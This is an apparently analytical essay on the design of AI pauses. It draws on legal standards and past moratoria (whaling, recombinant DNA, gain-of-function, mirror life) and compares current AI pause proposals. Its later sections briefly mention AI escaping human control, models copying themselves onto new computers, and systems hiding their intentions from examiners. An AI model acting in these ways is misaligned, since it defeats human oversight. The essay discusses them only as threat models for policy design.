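People can sometimes act without first settling their disagreements about value. Sen's partial ordering ranks one option above another if every reasonable way of valuing them does, and otherwise leaves the two unranked. Similarly, people can prefer an interim measure without choosing an end-state if the measure beats the alternative under every plausible one.

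The table gives invented scores for two groups, one that hopes for superintelligence under human supervision and one that hopes nobody ever builds it. Scores can be compared only within a column.

| Option | If the hope is supervised superintelligence | If the hope is no superintelligence | Compared with proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | 90 | 40 | |
| Pause for a year | 91 | 45 | Better for both, so no choice of end-state is needed |
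| Dismantle the chip factories | 70 | 80 | Worse for one and better for the other, so unranked |

Both groups prefer the one-year pause to proceeding, the first because it makes the launch safer and the second because it gives them time to campaign for a permanent ban. They can adopt it together while continuing to disagree, but dismantling the chip factories would go a long way towards deciding which group gets the future it wants. Anyone who proposes dismantling them does need to defend an end-state, or at least explain why one group's hope should carry less weight.

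Even for the pause, someone has to check that no plausible end-state reverses the result. This somewhat supports the weak form of the thesis, since drafters who had never thought about the long run might miss a group that would lose. The more end-states they count as plausible, the fewer measures will pass this check.

Gan reports risk separately from the services that customers lose, and doesn't convert one into the other. Under one of his policies, an 8% risk of catastrophe remains and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Preferring that policy to full speed requires judging how much service the extra safety is worth.

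People can also partly agree on how long a pause should be. In the earlier example, with a starting risk of 50%, each extra month of pause benefits a person until their own best date. A three-month pause is better than none for the person with 10 years left, for the younger people and for future generations, so all of them can support it. A much longer pause requires somebody to decide whose interests come first. A ten-year pause, for example, would cut the expected remaining life of the person with 10 years left from 700 years to about 430.

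## Legal standards for temporary restrictions and the record of past moratoria

In the worked example of a pause, a 3% chance that it would never end was enough to cancel its benefit. Nobody has measured the real chance, but past moratoria offer some evidence of how temporary restrictions outlast their terms. Courts and trade negotiators have also had to decide what a government must state before it may temporarily restrict an activity. Their rules show which kinds of target they have found necessary, although they weren't thinking about ideal theory.

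### The proportionality test

When a government limits a right, courts in Germany, Canada, the European Union and many other places ask whether the limit is proportionate. The test usually has four steps. The government must be pursuing a legitimate aim. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it helps advance that aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would advance the aim equally well. Finally, the burden on the people restricted must not be out of proportion to what the measure achieves.

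The EU's Court of Justice applied the test in 1990, when makers of veterinary drugs challenged a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. They argued, among other things, that the authorities could have calmed worried consumers with information instead. The court upheld the ban.

Every step of the test refers to the aim, so a government that can't name one fails immediately. A vague aim is nearly as bad. If a state defended a compute cap as promoting "safety" without saying which danger it meant, a judge couldn't tell whether a licensing scheme would work as well.

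None of the steps requires an end-state. The European Convention on Human Rights comes closest, because it allows limits on privacy and free expression only where they are "necessary in a democratic society". That phrase refers to a kind of society, but judges treat it as a description of what Europeans already have and use it to rule out some means. A government defending a restriction doesn't have to say what society should become.

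There is no separate step for an exit condition either, though a measure's length can affect the result. A cap may be necessary this year but not in three years, if researchers have reliable tests for dangerous models by then. The burden on the people it restricts also usually grows over time, so a government that can't say when it will review the cap will probably find it harder to show that the benefits outweigh the burden.

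### Provisional measures in trade law

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement) deals with temporary restrictions more directly. It requires members to base rules on food safety and on animal and plant health on scientific evidence. Article 5.7 makes an exception when the evidence is insufficient, allowing a member to adopt a provisional measure based on the relevant information available. The member must then seek the information it lacks and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

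Article 5.7 therefore requires a purpose, since the member must be protecting health against some risk, and a kind of exit condition, but no end date. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) stresses that how long such a measure stays provisional depends on the state of scientific knowledge, not on a fixed period. It adds that governments should not be able to use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse delays in the research. A government that relies on Article 5.7 has to seek out new information, whereas in the economists' models of option value the information arrives while the decision-maker waits.

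The communication also gave general guidance on precaution in other fields, such as the environment. Officials should start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. They should fit the measure to a chosen level of protection, without aiming for zero risk, and look for less restrictive alternatives. They should compare the short- and long-term costs and benefits of acting and not acting. A total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others.

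This standard for a measure's purpose is demanding, because a government has to decide how much risk it will accept as well as which harm it fears. The European Commission wanted measures to stay in place as long as the science is inconclusive and society considers the risk too high. A restriction may therefore end because scientists have learned more or because people have decided to accept the risk. The Commission called the choice of an acceptable risk eminently political, and a government can change that choice without any new evidence.

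The guidance does not call for an end-state. Officials do have to consider effects that might appear only after ten or twenty years, or in later generations, but they need forecasts to do this and don't need to define an ideal.

The legal position is less clear when a government adopts a provisional measure properly and then does no research. *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement* (Lang 2008) identifies this as a problem that WTO judges had left unresolved. If the measure lapsed, the public would lose its protection because officials had failed to do the research. If the failure had no consequence, a WTO member could keep a "provisional" rule indefinitely by not doing the research. An AI treaty with a duty to study the danger would face the same problem, and its drafters would do better to name the body that must do the research and arrange the funding in advance.

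A stated exit condition also does not excuse a long delay. *European Communities Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* analyses a dispute in which other countries complained that EU members had agreed to approve no more genetically modified products until they had a stricter regulatory system in place. The freeze lasted from 1999 to 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel found that it had caused undue delay in the handling of applications, even though the stricter system gave the EU members a goal of sorts. The panel also held that bans by individual member states fell outside Article 5.7, because there was enough evidence for a proper risk assessment.

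### Thirty-two months at Lake Tahoe

In one American land-use case, planners stopped people from building because they had not yet decided what they wanted. Development around Lake Tahoe, on the border between California and Nevada, had been clouding the lake since the 1950s, partly because hard surfaces increase the runoff into it. Firestone (2003) recounts in *Temporary Moratoria and Regulatory Takings Jurisprudence After Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council* that the two states first tried zoning, but their joint planning agency allowed too many exceptions. In 1980 they gave the agency 18 months to set environmental standards and another year to write a regional plan that would meet them. The agency soon realised it would be late and banned building on the most sensitive land until the plan was ready. It renewed the ban once, for a total of 32 months.

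The states argued for halting construction before there was a plan because builders might otherwise use up all the development the region could bear, or build in ways "out of harmony with the ultimate plan". This is another case of transitional complexity, since houses built in 1981 could have ruled out the best plan of 1984, and the planners could see that risk without knowing what the best plan was.

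Landowners sued for compensation, arguing that the government had in effect taken their property. They did not dispute that the restrictions suited the government's purpose. A district court ruled for the landowners, largely because the moratoria had no fixed end date and so did not seem temporary. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a moratorium of this kind does not automatically entitle owners to compensation, and that courts must consider the circumstances of each case.

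The majority thought that automatic compensation would make planning too expensive or push officials into hasty decisions. It would also have odd results, since an owner who permanently lost 95% of her land's value would have to argue for compensation, while one who could not use her land for five days would receive it automatically. If communities had to give up moratoria, owners would rush to build before a plan took effect. The justices also gave weight to the agency's good faith and to the public's chance to take part in the planning.

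The court in Tahoe-Sierra said that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism", although length is only one factor. Daily Journal's *Tahoe-Sierra Will Encourage Use of State's Moratorium Law* notes that the court left firm time limits to state legislatures, and that California law allows interim ordinances of up to two years. The dissenting justices counted the later litigation as part of the delay. According to CP&DR, a publication on California planning, they put the delay at nearly six years and would have made the government pay compensation.

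The court accepted a purpose and an exit condition tied to an event, with no set date. It did not require an end-state to exist at the start. But the moratorium would end when the plan was finished, so the planners were obliged to produce a modest long-run target. Of these legal standards, this one comes closest to what critics of AI pauses ask for, and even here the restriction came before the target. The ruling also covered only who must pay for a moratorium, and a government that owes no compensation may still have made a poor decision.

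The majority pointed out that land recovers its value as soon as a temporary ban ends. This part of its reasoning applies poorly to AI, because a company six months ahead of its rivals may permanently lose its lead during a two-year pause.

The agency adopted its plan in April 1984, eight months late. California immediately challenged it as too weak, and a court blocked it until the agency produced a revised version in 1987. That version kept the ban on new construction on sensitive land, so for some owners the temporary restriction became lasting. *Celebrating Tahoe-Sierra* traces many of the 1987 restrictions to information from a water-quality plan that the agency worked on partly during the moratorium. In 2016, Legal Planet's *Tahoe Regional Planning Agency Wins Big in Ninth Circuit* called the agency's more recent planning "painfully slow" but reported that the decline in the lake's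 clarity had stopped.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding genes from viruses that cause cancer. They wanted to keep a dangerous microbe from spreading beyond the laboratory, and asked colleagues to wait until somebody had assessed the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them. To reach that point, they proposed an international meeting early the next year and guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

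About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment, but that a few kinds of experiment should stay off limits. NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them two years later, as fears eased.

Those guidelines have lasted for half a century. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards, including natural disease agents, and removes red tape for low-risk work. NIH took comments until October 2026. The moratorium ended quickly, but it left a permanent system of oversight that officials could tighten or loosen.

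Berg and his colleagues did not describe an end-state. Critics of Asilomar, such as the Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff, object that the organisers reduced a large public question to one of laboratory safety. The organisers left out biological weapons, the alteration of human beings and who would profit. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living bacterium.

This is probably the best example of harm from the lack of a stated long-run target, but it is weak. The letter was about microbes escaping from laboratories, and legislatures remained free to deal with ownership and weapons. If scientists had waited until everyone agreed on those matters, patients would have waited longer for human insulin, which engineered bacteria were producing by the early 1980s. A fairer complaint is that the meeting's success made the larger questions seem settled when nobody had discussed them.

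### Commercial whaling

A 1946 treaty set up the International Whaling Commission to conserve whales and so make possible "the orderly development of the whaling industry". For decades the commission set catch limits that were far too high, and one species after another collapsed. In July 1982 its members voted to reduce the commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. They also agreed to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and consider setting other limits.

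The whaling moratorium had a review date and a clear purpose, which was to protect whales while scientists found out how many there were. Unusually, it also had a long-run target, because the goal of the treaty behind it was a lasting whaling industry.

The review did not end the moratorium. The commission's scientists developed a cautious procedure for calculating safe catches. Philip Hammond, who chaired the scientific committee, resigned in 1993 over the commission's treatment of the committee's advice. The commission accepted the procedure in principle in 1994, but members would not use it until they had agreed on a system of inspection, and those talks broke down. In 2018 a majority declared commercial whaling no longer necessary.

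Changing the limits takes three quarters of the votes, which neither side has. The zero limit was still in place after the commission's meeting in 2024, more than 40 years after the vote. Norway hunts under a formal objection, and Iceland has hunted under a reservation. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

Whaling governments regard this as a breach of faith. They had understood the moratorium as a pause for research, but when the research showed that some stocks could be hunted safely, the majority found other reasons to keep the ban. On this view, the commission stopped doing the job its treaty gave it and drove out a member it could otherwise have supervised.

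Supporters of the moratorium consider it one of the great successes of conservation. Many humpback populations have recovered strongly, though Antarctic blue whales remain far below their former numbers. The 1982 text required the commission to assess the stocks and "consider" new limits, but not to raise them. Public opinion in many countries had also shifted, from wanting to keep enough whales to hunt to opposing whaling altogether. Supporters see no reason to hold members to an aim they no longer believe in.

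The moratorium's supporters have the better case on its wording. Japan and Norway voted against it, so they were not misled into voting for it. But the whaling governments' experience matters for AI whatever the legal merits of their case. A state that expects a "temporary" compute cap to last indefinitely, as the whaling moratorium has, may refuse to join, or insist on an expiry date that ends the cap while the danger remains. This is a better argument for saying honestly what a review can and cannot change than for describing an end-state, since the whaling treaty already had one.

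### Gain-of-function research

Some biologists give viruses and other pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how dangerous they could become. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new projects of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked scientists to pause existing ones voluntarily. It wanted to avoid a laboratory accident that might start a pandemic. The pause was to last until officials had weighed the risks and benefits and adopted a policy on funding such work.

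NIH lifted the ban in December 2017, after a little over three years, and added an extra layer of review, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). The ban ended in an orderly way, but Reason (2025) reports that the review panel looked at only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause. NIH immediately stopped accepting applications for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and said it would suspend existing funding, according to its *Implementation Update*. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'* reported in June that NIH expected to resume funding in countries that posed no threat once a new oversight system was in effect. Officials had 120 days to write the policy but took more than 14 months.

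The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned much of the pause into a lasting ban. It forbids federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen or the revival of an extinct one, if serious harm to society could follow. Borderline projects may receive funding only after an independent panel confirms that they fall outside the ban. Officials must review the policy at least every four years, but it includes no condition for lifting the ban.

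According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), existing projects will stay suspended after the policy's publication until agencies have issued guidance and the new panel exists. The panel was due by mid-October. Under one passage of the policy, guidance was due by 17 November 2026, while another allows agencies until January 2027. In September, the 40 projects that NIH had suspended the year before were still waiting, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the controversy.

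About half of those projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Critics cited by Huxiu see this as a sign that the rules cover research unlikely to start a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could be too loose or too strict. They object to the vague definition of the harm, which officials could correct by stating the policy's purpose more exactly, without deciding what biology should look like in fifty years.

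A long-run target might also have helped laboratories plan. The two pauses had nearly the same exit condition, the adoption of a new policy, but one led to case-by-case approval and the other to prohibition. A scientist whose grant was on hold in 2025 knew that a new policy would settle the matter, but not whether it would allow the work. If the government had said whether it thought the public should ever pay for making pathogens more dangerous, laboratories could have decided sooner whether to wait or move into other work. An AI company facing a pause "until a regulatory framework is in place" would have the same uncertainty.

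### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life almost always uses the same one. Mirror life would be an organism built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026) writes in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned against trying to create mirror bacteria, supporting the warning with a 299-page technical report. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules and might not detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several members of the group had hoped to create mirror organisms until their own analysis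 changed their minds.

According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, an article on the Russian-language site kz24.news, 38 researchers warned that nobody should create mirror bacteria until there is convincing evidence that they are safe. There is no deadline and no official body to judge the evidence.

It may be very hard to meet that condition. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* presents a report in which the research organisation RAND argues that the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. In that case, nobody could safely make a mirror bacterium and observe it, which would provide the most direct evidence. Scientists can still study single mirror molecules and how immune systems react to them. If that research never provides enough evidence to meet the condition, the conditional ban will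 in effect be permanent.

The scientists who called for restraint can easily accept this condition because they would give up little. Mirror molecules may make long-lasting drugs, and the proposed limits would still allow research on them. The same kind of condition would be much harder to accept for AI. If only experiments on a superintelligence could show that superintelligence was safe, and states banned those experiments until someone had shown it, they would permanently give up all its benefits without having decided to. Drafters who want a conditional ban to remain conditional therefore have to name evidence that people could gather while the ban is in force.

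Compliance with the call has so far been largely voluntary. The U.S. Government policy bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories. According to Huxiu, no government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage. Later that month, specialists met at a conference in Singapore to discuss it. The moratorium has held for two years, but nobody is yet able to create a mirror organism.

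### What decided whether a moratorium ended

The table sets out the cases by purpose, exit condition and end-state, with the two pauses on gain-of-function research in separate rows.

| Restriction | Purpose | Exit condition | Stated end-state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Keep engineered microbes from spreading | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | None | Most work resumed from 1975; NIH guidelines from 1976, now under revision |
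| Commercial whaling, adopted 1982 | Protect whale stocks | Assessment by 1990, then a three-quarters vote | A lasting whaling industry, in the 1946 treaty | Never lifted; some states hunt regardless |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Prevent a pandemic from a laboratory | A new funding policy | None | Lifted after 38 months, with case-by-case review |
| Gain-of-function funding, from May 2025 | The same | A new policy, then guidance and a review panel | None | Lasting funding ban from July 2026; flagged projects still on hold in September |
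| Mirror life, from December 2024 | Prevent irreversible harm to people and nature | Convincing evidence of safety | None | Mostly voluntary; no mirror organism exists |

All of these restrictions had an exit condition or at least a review date, so they can't show that stating one makes an orderly end more likely. Only two ended with the work resuming, and they differed from the whaling moratorium in who had to agree to end them. Nearly everyone at Asilomar wanted the research to continue and disagreed only about precautions. A single government could end the 2014 pause once it had written its policy. Ending the whaling moratorium required three quarters of the whaling commission's members, who no longer agreed on whether there should be any whaling.

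This gives some support to the weak form of the thesis, because agreement on the long run does seem to make a restriction easier to end. But the biologists at Asilomar agreed without writing their goal down, while the whaling commission's members stopped agreeing on a goal they had put in writing. A stated target is therefore poor evidence that people share it, and even poorer evidence that they will share it in ten years.

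The whaling moratorium may have passed only because it did not specify an end-state. The proposal needed three quarters of the votes cast for and against, and the vote was 25 to 7 with five abstentions, so it would have failed if two supporters had voted no. A proposal to end commercial whaling permanently could easily have lost two supporters. The two sides disagree about whether the vagueness did harm, because it gave whales forty years of protection but left Japan and Norway feeling cheated.

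Five restrictions are too few to show how often temporary restrictions become permanent, and they are a biased sample because they are famous. A moratorium that ended on time attracts fewer books than one that lasted for decades, so the whaling case may make permanence look likelier than it is. It is also easy to find a feature that seems to explain the outcome once the outcome is known.

A more serious difference is that AI companies earn a great deal from the activity a pause would stop. Whaling was a declining industry by 1982, recombinant DNA had scarcely any commercial products in 1974, and nobody sells mirror bacteria. The US government could pause gain-of-function research because it was paying for much of it, and it acknowledged in its 2026 policy that stopping privately funded work would take new legislation. The money at stake in AI probably makes a pause harder to start and easier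 to end too soon, so these cases give less reason to fear an indefinite AI pause than the whaling case alone suggests. Arms-control treaties are a closer precedent for a pause between rival states.

The whaling moratorium stays in force past its review date until members agree on something else, so a minority of just over a quarter can keep it in place indefinitely. A sunset clause gives the same blocking power to those who want a restriction to end. Anyone drafting a compute cap has to choose between these rules by deciding whether it would be worse to keep a cap that is no longer needed or to lose one that still is. For a cap meant to prevent extinction, losing it too early looks worse, unless its enforcers are likely to become a lasting danger themselves.

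## What AI proposals and their supporters say they aim at

Most of the past moratoria began without a stated end-state, and so would most of the restrictions now proposed for AI. The proposers usually say what should end the restriction, but their answers differ widely. Since 2023 the best-known campaign has moved from a fixed term to a test of scientific opinion, and a bill in the US Congress relies on the creation of a new government agency.

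### Dates, conditions and bans

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The letter raised fears that AI would flood the world with propaganda, take over fulfilling jobs and eventually escape human control. Labs and outside experts would spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, and developers would help governments set up regulators, audits, liability rules and public funding for safety research. The letter also describes something like a long-run target, a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the benefits of the systems they already have while society adapts.

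Six months, ending in September, was too little time for the work the signatories wanted done, which included developing protocols to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The words "at least" allow for a longer pause, but the letter doesn't say who would decide whether to extend it. Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request did not cover all AI research or the use of products already on the market.

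The institute dropped the date from its next big campaign. More than 134,000 people have signed its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. The signatories want nobody to develop superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it "safely and controllably". The title of one commentary, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, makes clear that the request is provisional.

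The sentence calling for a prohibition contains no picture of the future. About five months later, in March 2026, the institute published a separate Pro-Human AI Declaration with a broad coalition. The declaration loosely describes an end-state in which trustworthy AI amplifies human potential, protects liberty and strengthens communities, and contrasts it with a world where machines replace people in more and more roles.

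The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for which Scher and colleagues drafted their compute cap, wants a restriction in two stages. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 account of one of its research papers, recommends that states first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring equipment to halt dangerous AI work everywhere. They could then use it for a short pause, perhaps after an AI disaster frightened them into acting. The pause would give them time to arrange a long moratorium, which would last until researchers understood AI well enough to build powerful systems safely. Narrow AI for biology and medicine could continue throughout.

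The short pause would therefore become a longer restriction. MIRI says so openly, so a government that agreed to the pause would know what its advocates wanted next. The off switch comes first, and people have reason to want the ability to stop whether they hope for superintelligence one day or never want it. MIRI expects it to appeal also to people who worry more about terrorism or instability between states than about extinction. Scher and colleagues hope that their draft agreement can serve as "an end goal for AI governance", which states would approach in stages, but they mean the goal of a political effort, not a lasting condition of society.

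In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that combines a pause with a permanent ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of the bill, says that nobody could ever develop or deploy superintelligence. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new federal agency was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) adds that developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, and that some violations could bring 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law and is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

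Not all of the bill's supporters describe it the same way. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents both the permanent ban and the temporary pause, but Sanders's social media post that day mentioned only a pause. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill, told reporters that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is less than a permanent ban.

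In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejects the bill but says that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. He objects that the bill's ban is permanent and that the United States would fall behind by adopting it alone, although the bill would also make a worldwide ban the aim of US foreign policy.

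Marcus is right to treat the two parts differently. Someone who proposes a pause can leave open whether superintelligence should ever exist, but someone who proposes a permanent ban has to defend the view that it never should. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but its opponents would need a majority to do so, while its supporters would only need to block them.

The bill's wording may also make the pause and the ban hard to tell apart. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill forbids any system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research, so the magazine concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies already have. If that reading is correct, companies would still be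 unable to work on the systems they had been waiting to develop, even after the agency finished its rules and ended the pause.

Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He describes it as a limit to keep until people have better control of the situation, which gives the limit a purpose and a rough condition for lifting it. The bill may also attract some Republicans who would never vote for a new government department.

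### The stated aims side by side

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* has the most developed long-run target of these proposals, with three phases that end in a flourishing civilisation. Meta's safety framework, as it stood in 2025, committed the company to stop developing a model if it could not mitigate the model's critical risks, which implies that work could resume once the company could mitigate them. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't have to stop development.

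In March 2026, Sanders also introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, the sharing of wealth and the effects of data centres on their neighbours.

| Measure | Purpose | Exit condition | Long-run target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Prevent propaganda, job losses and loss of control | At least six months | An "AI summer", in outline |
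| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Prevent harms ranging from job losses to extinction | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | None; a separate declaration followed in 2026 |
| MIRI's pause and moratorium, 2026 | Prevent extinction, misuse, war and lasting tyranny | Enough understanding to build powerful AI safely | None beyond the exit condition |
| *A Narrow Path* | Prevent superintelligence for 20 years | A first phase of 20 years | Stable international oversight, then a flourishing civilisation |
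| Data centre moratorium bill, March 2026 | Protect workers, consumers, the environment and humanity | New laws on all of these | An economy in which workers share the gains from AI |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026: the pause | Make advanced AI safe and secure | A new agency with rules and a review process | None |
| The same bill: the ban | Keep AI under human control | None | A world without superintelligence |
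| Meta's framework, 2025 | Avoid critical risks from Meta's own models | The company can mitigate the risk | None |
| EU compute threshold, 2024 | Manage systemic risks | None, though the European Commission can change the figure | None specific to the threshold |

Every measure has a purpose, and most have some kind of exit condition, so the critics are largely wrong if they mean that campaigners never say when a restriction should end. Their criticism is stronger when it concerns end-states, which most of the proposals leave out or cover in a few sentences. The EU threshold reasonably has no exit condition, because legislators intended the duties to last. The rule instead needs a way to update the figure as chips and algorithms improve.

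Opponents of AI restrictions sometimes describe the future more fully than supporters do. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. In MIRI's, a better future is possible only once people have secured safety and survival. The investor Marc Andreessen imagines technology driving growth without limit until scarcity disappears, and treats regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms AI already does, wants technology that serves marginalised communities and thinks people should be free to refuse systems that hurt them.

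Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one text for each camp, so their comparison can't show what most people in any camp believe. But an attractive end-state does not justify a policy by itself. A reader of Andreessen's manifesto could want everything he describes and still think that the fastest route to it carries too great a risk of disaster.

### Who would decide when to lift a restriction

Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence could disagree about which survey results would show the "broad scientific consensus" it requires before the prohibition is lifted. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. If a later survey put that share at 5%, some signatories would call that a consensus, while others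 would say it was far too early to lift the prohibition if one expert in twenty still saw such a danger.

The signatories also don't specify whose opinion counts. Many of the people who know the most advanced systems best work for the companies that want to build superintelligence. Excluding them would waste their knowledge, but including them would give the companies a say in lifting their own restriction. Because the wording is "will be done safely," the experts would also have to judge the developers as well as the science. A researcher might believe that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company in a hurry would follow it.

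Public support is easier to measure, but the statement doesn't say whose support is required. An American majority in favour of superintelligence would mean little to people in countries that faced the same danger and opposed the project.

Vague standards can work well if somebody has the authority to apply them. Juries, for example, decide what counts as reasonable doubt without a percentage to guide them. The main weakness of the statement's exit condition is that it provides no such authority. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, has since suggested wording that does, and Marcus recommends it to Sanders and Casar. Companies could develop more capable systems only if they showed "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. The authority would still have to decide how much was sufficient,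 but the companies would know that they had to provide the evidence and would have a reason to pay for the research.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement leaves decisions to an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. They kept the council small so that it could change the rules quickly. Two governments may well reach a decision more easily than the dozens that would have to vote to end the whaling moratorium. But if both must consent, either can keep the cap in place, and other countries would be subject to a limit they had no vote on.

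The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would end once an agency exists and has published its rules. This is the easiest exit condition to check, because anyone can see whether it has been met, but it has little connection to the danger. The agency could publish weak rules in its first month and let dangerous work resume, or spend ten years on strict ones while safe work stayed paused.

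The data centre bill has a much longer list of conditions for resuming construction. The government would have to review AI products before their release and have policies that prevent AI from displacing workers and share the companies' wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and they would have to provide union jobs. Affected communities could reject them.

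This is the only case in the table where the exit condition includes part of an end-state, and it shows a drawback of doing so. If researchers found a reliable way to align superintelligence, the moratorium would continue because the laws on wealth, jobs and electricity would still be missing. Each added goal gives somebody another reason to keep the restriction after the danger has passed. In practice, Congress could end the moratorium without meeting every condition, since the moratorium ends when a new law expressly terminates it and Congress can always amend its own conditions. The list is better understood as a set of demands than as a test an official could apply.

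### The pause debate of 2023

No leading lab had stopped training by September 2023, when the six months requested in the pause letter ran out. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) gathered the signatories' views on what should happen next. In the same month the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a written debate about pausing AI. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but the blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Pause For Thought* that the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. The letter was a compromise, and many of the participants had signed it to show support for one of the stronger positions behind it.

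Alexander thought that a fixed six-month pause might do nothing, because companies probably needed longer than that to prepare their next big training runs anyway. He thought it might even make matters worse. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress would resume with a jump, and researchers would have less chance to find faults in intermediate systems. Companies and countries that cared about safety would also be the most likely to comply, and would fall behind those that didn't. Researchers would gain six months for safety work, but without the stronger models that would make the work most useful.

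The alternatives tied the pause to conditions rather than fixed dates. In what Alexander calls a surgical pause, developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous and resume just before they lose their lead over less careful rivals. If China were two years behind, the West could pause for slightly less than two years. David Manheim, who works on AI policy, preferred to pause until governments had set up a regulator resembling the US Food and Drug Administration. Sanders and Casar propose this second kind of pause.

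Others wanted evaluations to trigger the pause. A regulator might test whether a model could copy itself onto new computers and keep running without help, and order a stop if it could reliably complete most of the steps. Development would resume when the company had shown that the danger would not arise. Under this design, researchers would have stronger models to study, and companies would not have to give up anything they were already doing. Persuading people not to build a very dangerous system is also easier than persuading them to stop at GPT-4. However, companies may learn to game the tests, and such a rule is harder to explain in a slogan. One participant, an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab, preferred this design whether the pause was a stopgap or permanent, so at least one expert could choose among the designs without first choosing an end-state.

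Matthew Barnett argued that any of these pauses might last far longer than its supporters intended. He divided past moratoria into those that governments soon lifted, such as the one on recombinant DNA, and those that became lasting bans, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. Governments can also end an activity without banning it. *Pause For Thought* notes that US regulators allowed almost no new nuclear plants for several decades.

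Barnett had two reasons to expect AI to join the lasting bans. The first is that many people fear an advanced system could hide its intentions even under close examination, and if developers must prove that a system isn't doing so, they may fail for decades. The second is that ending a pause becomes more frightening the longer it lasts. Chips accumulate and improve, the expected jump in capabilities grows, and a cautious government has a stronger reason each year to wait another year. He thought that keeping a pause going for decades might eventually require something like a global police state, because training an advanced AI would become so cheap.

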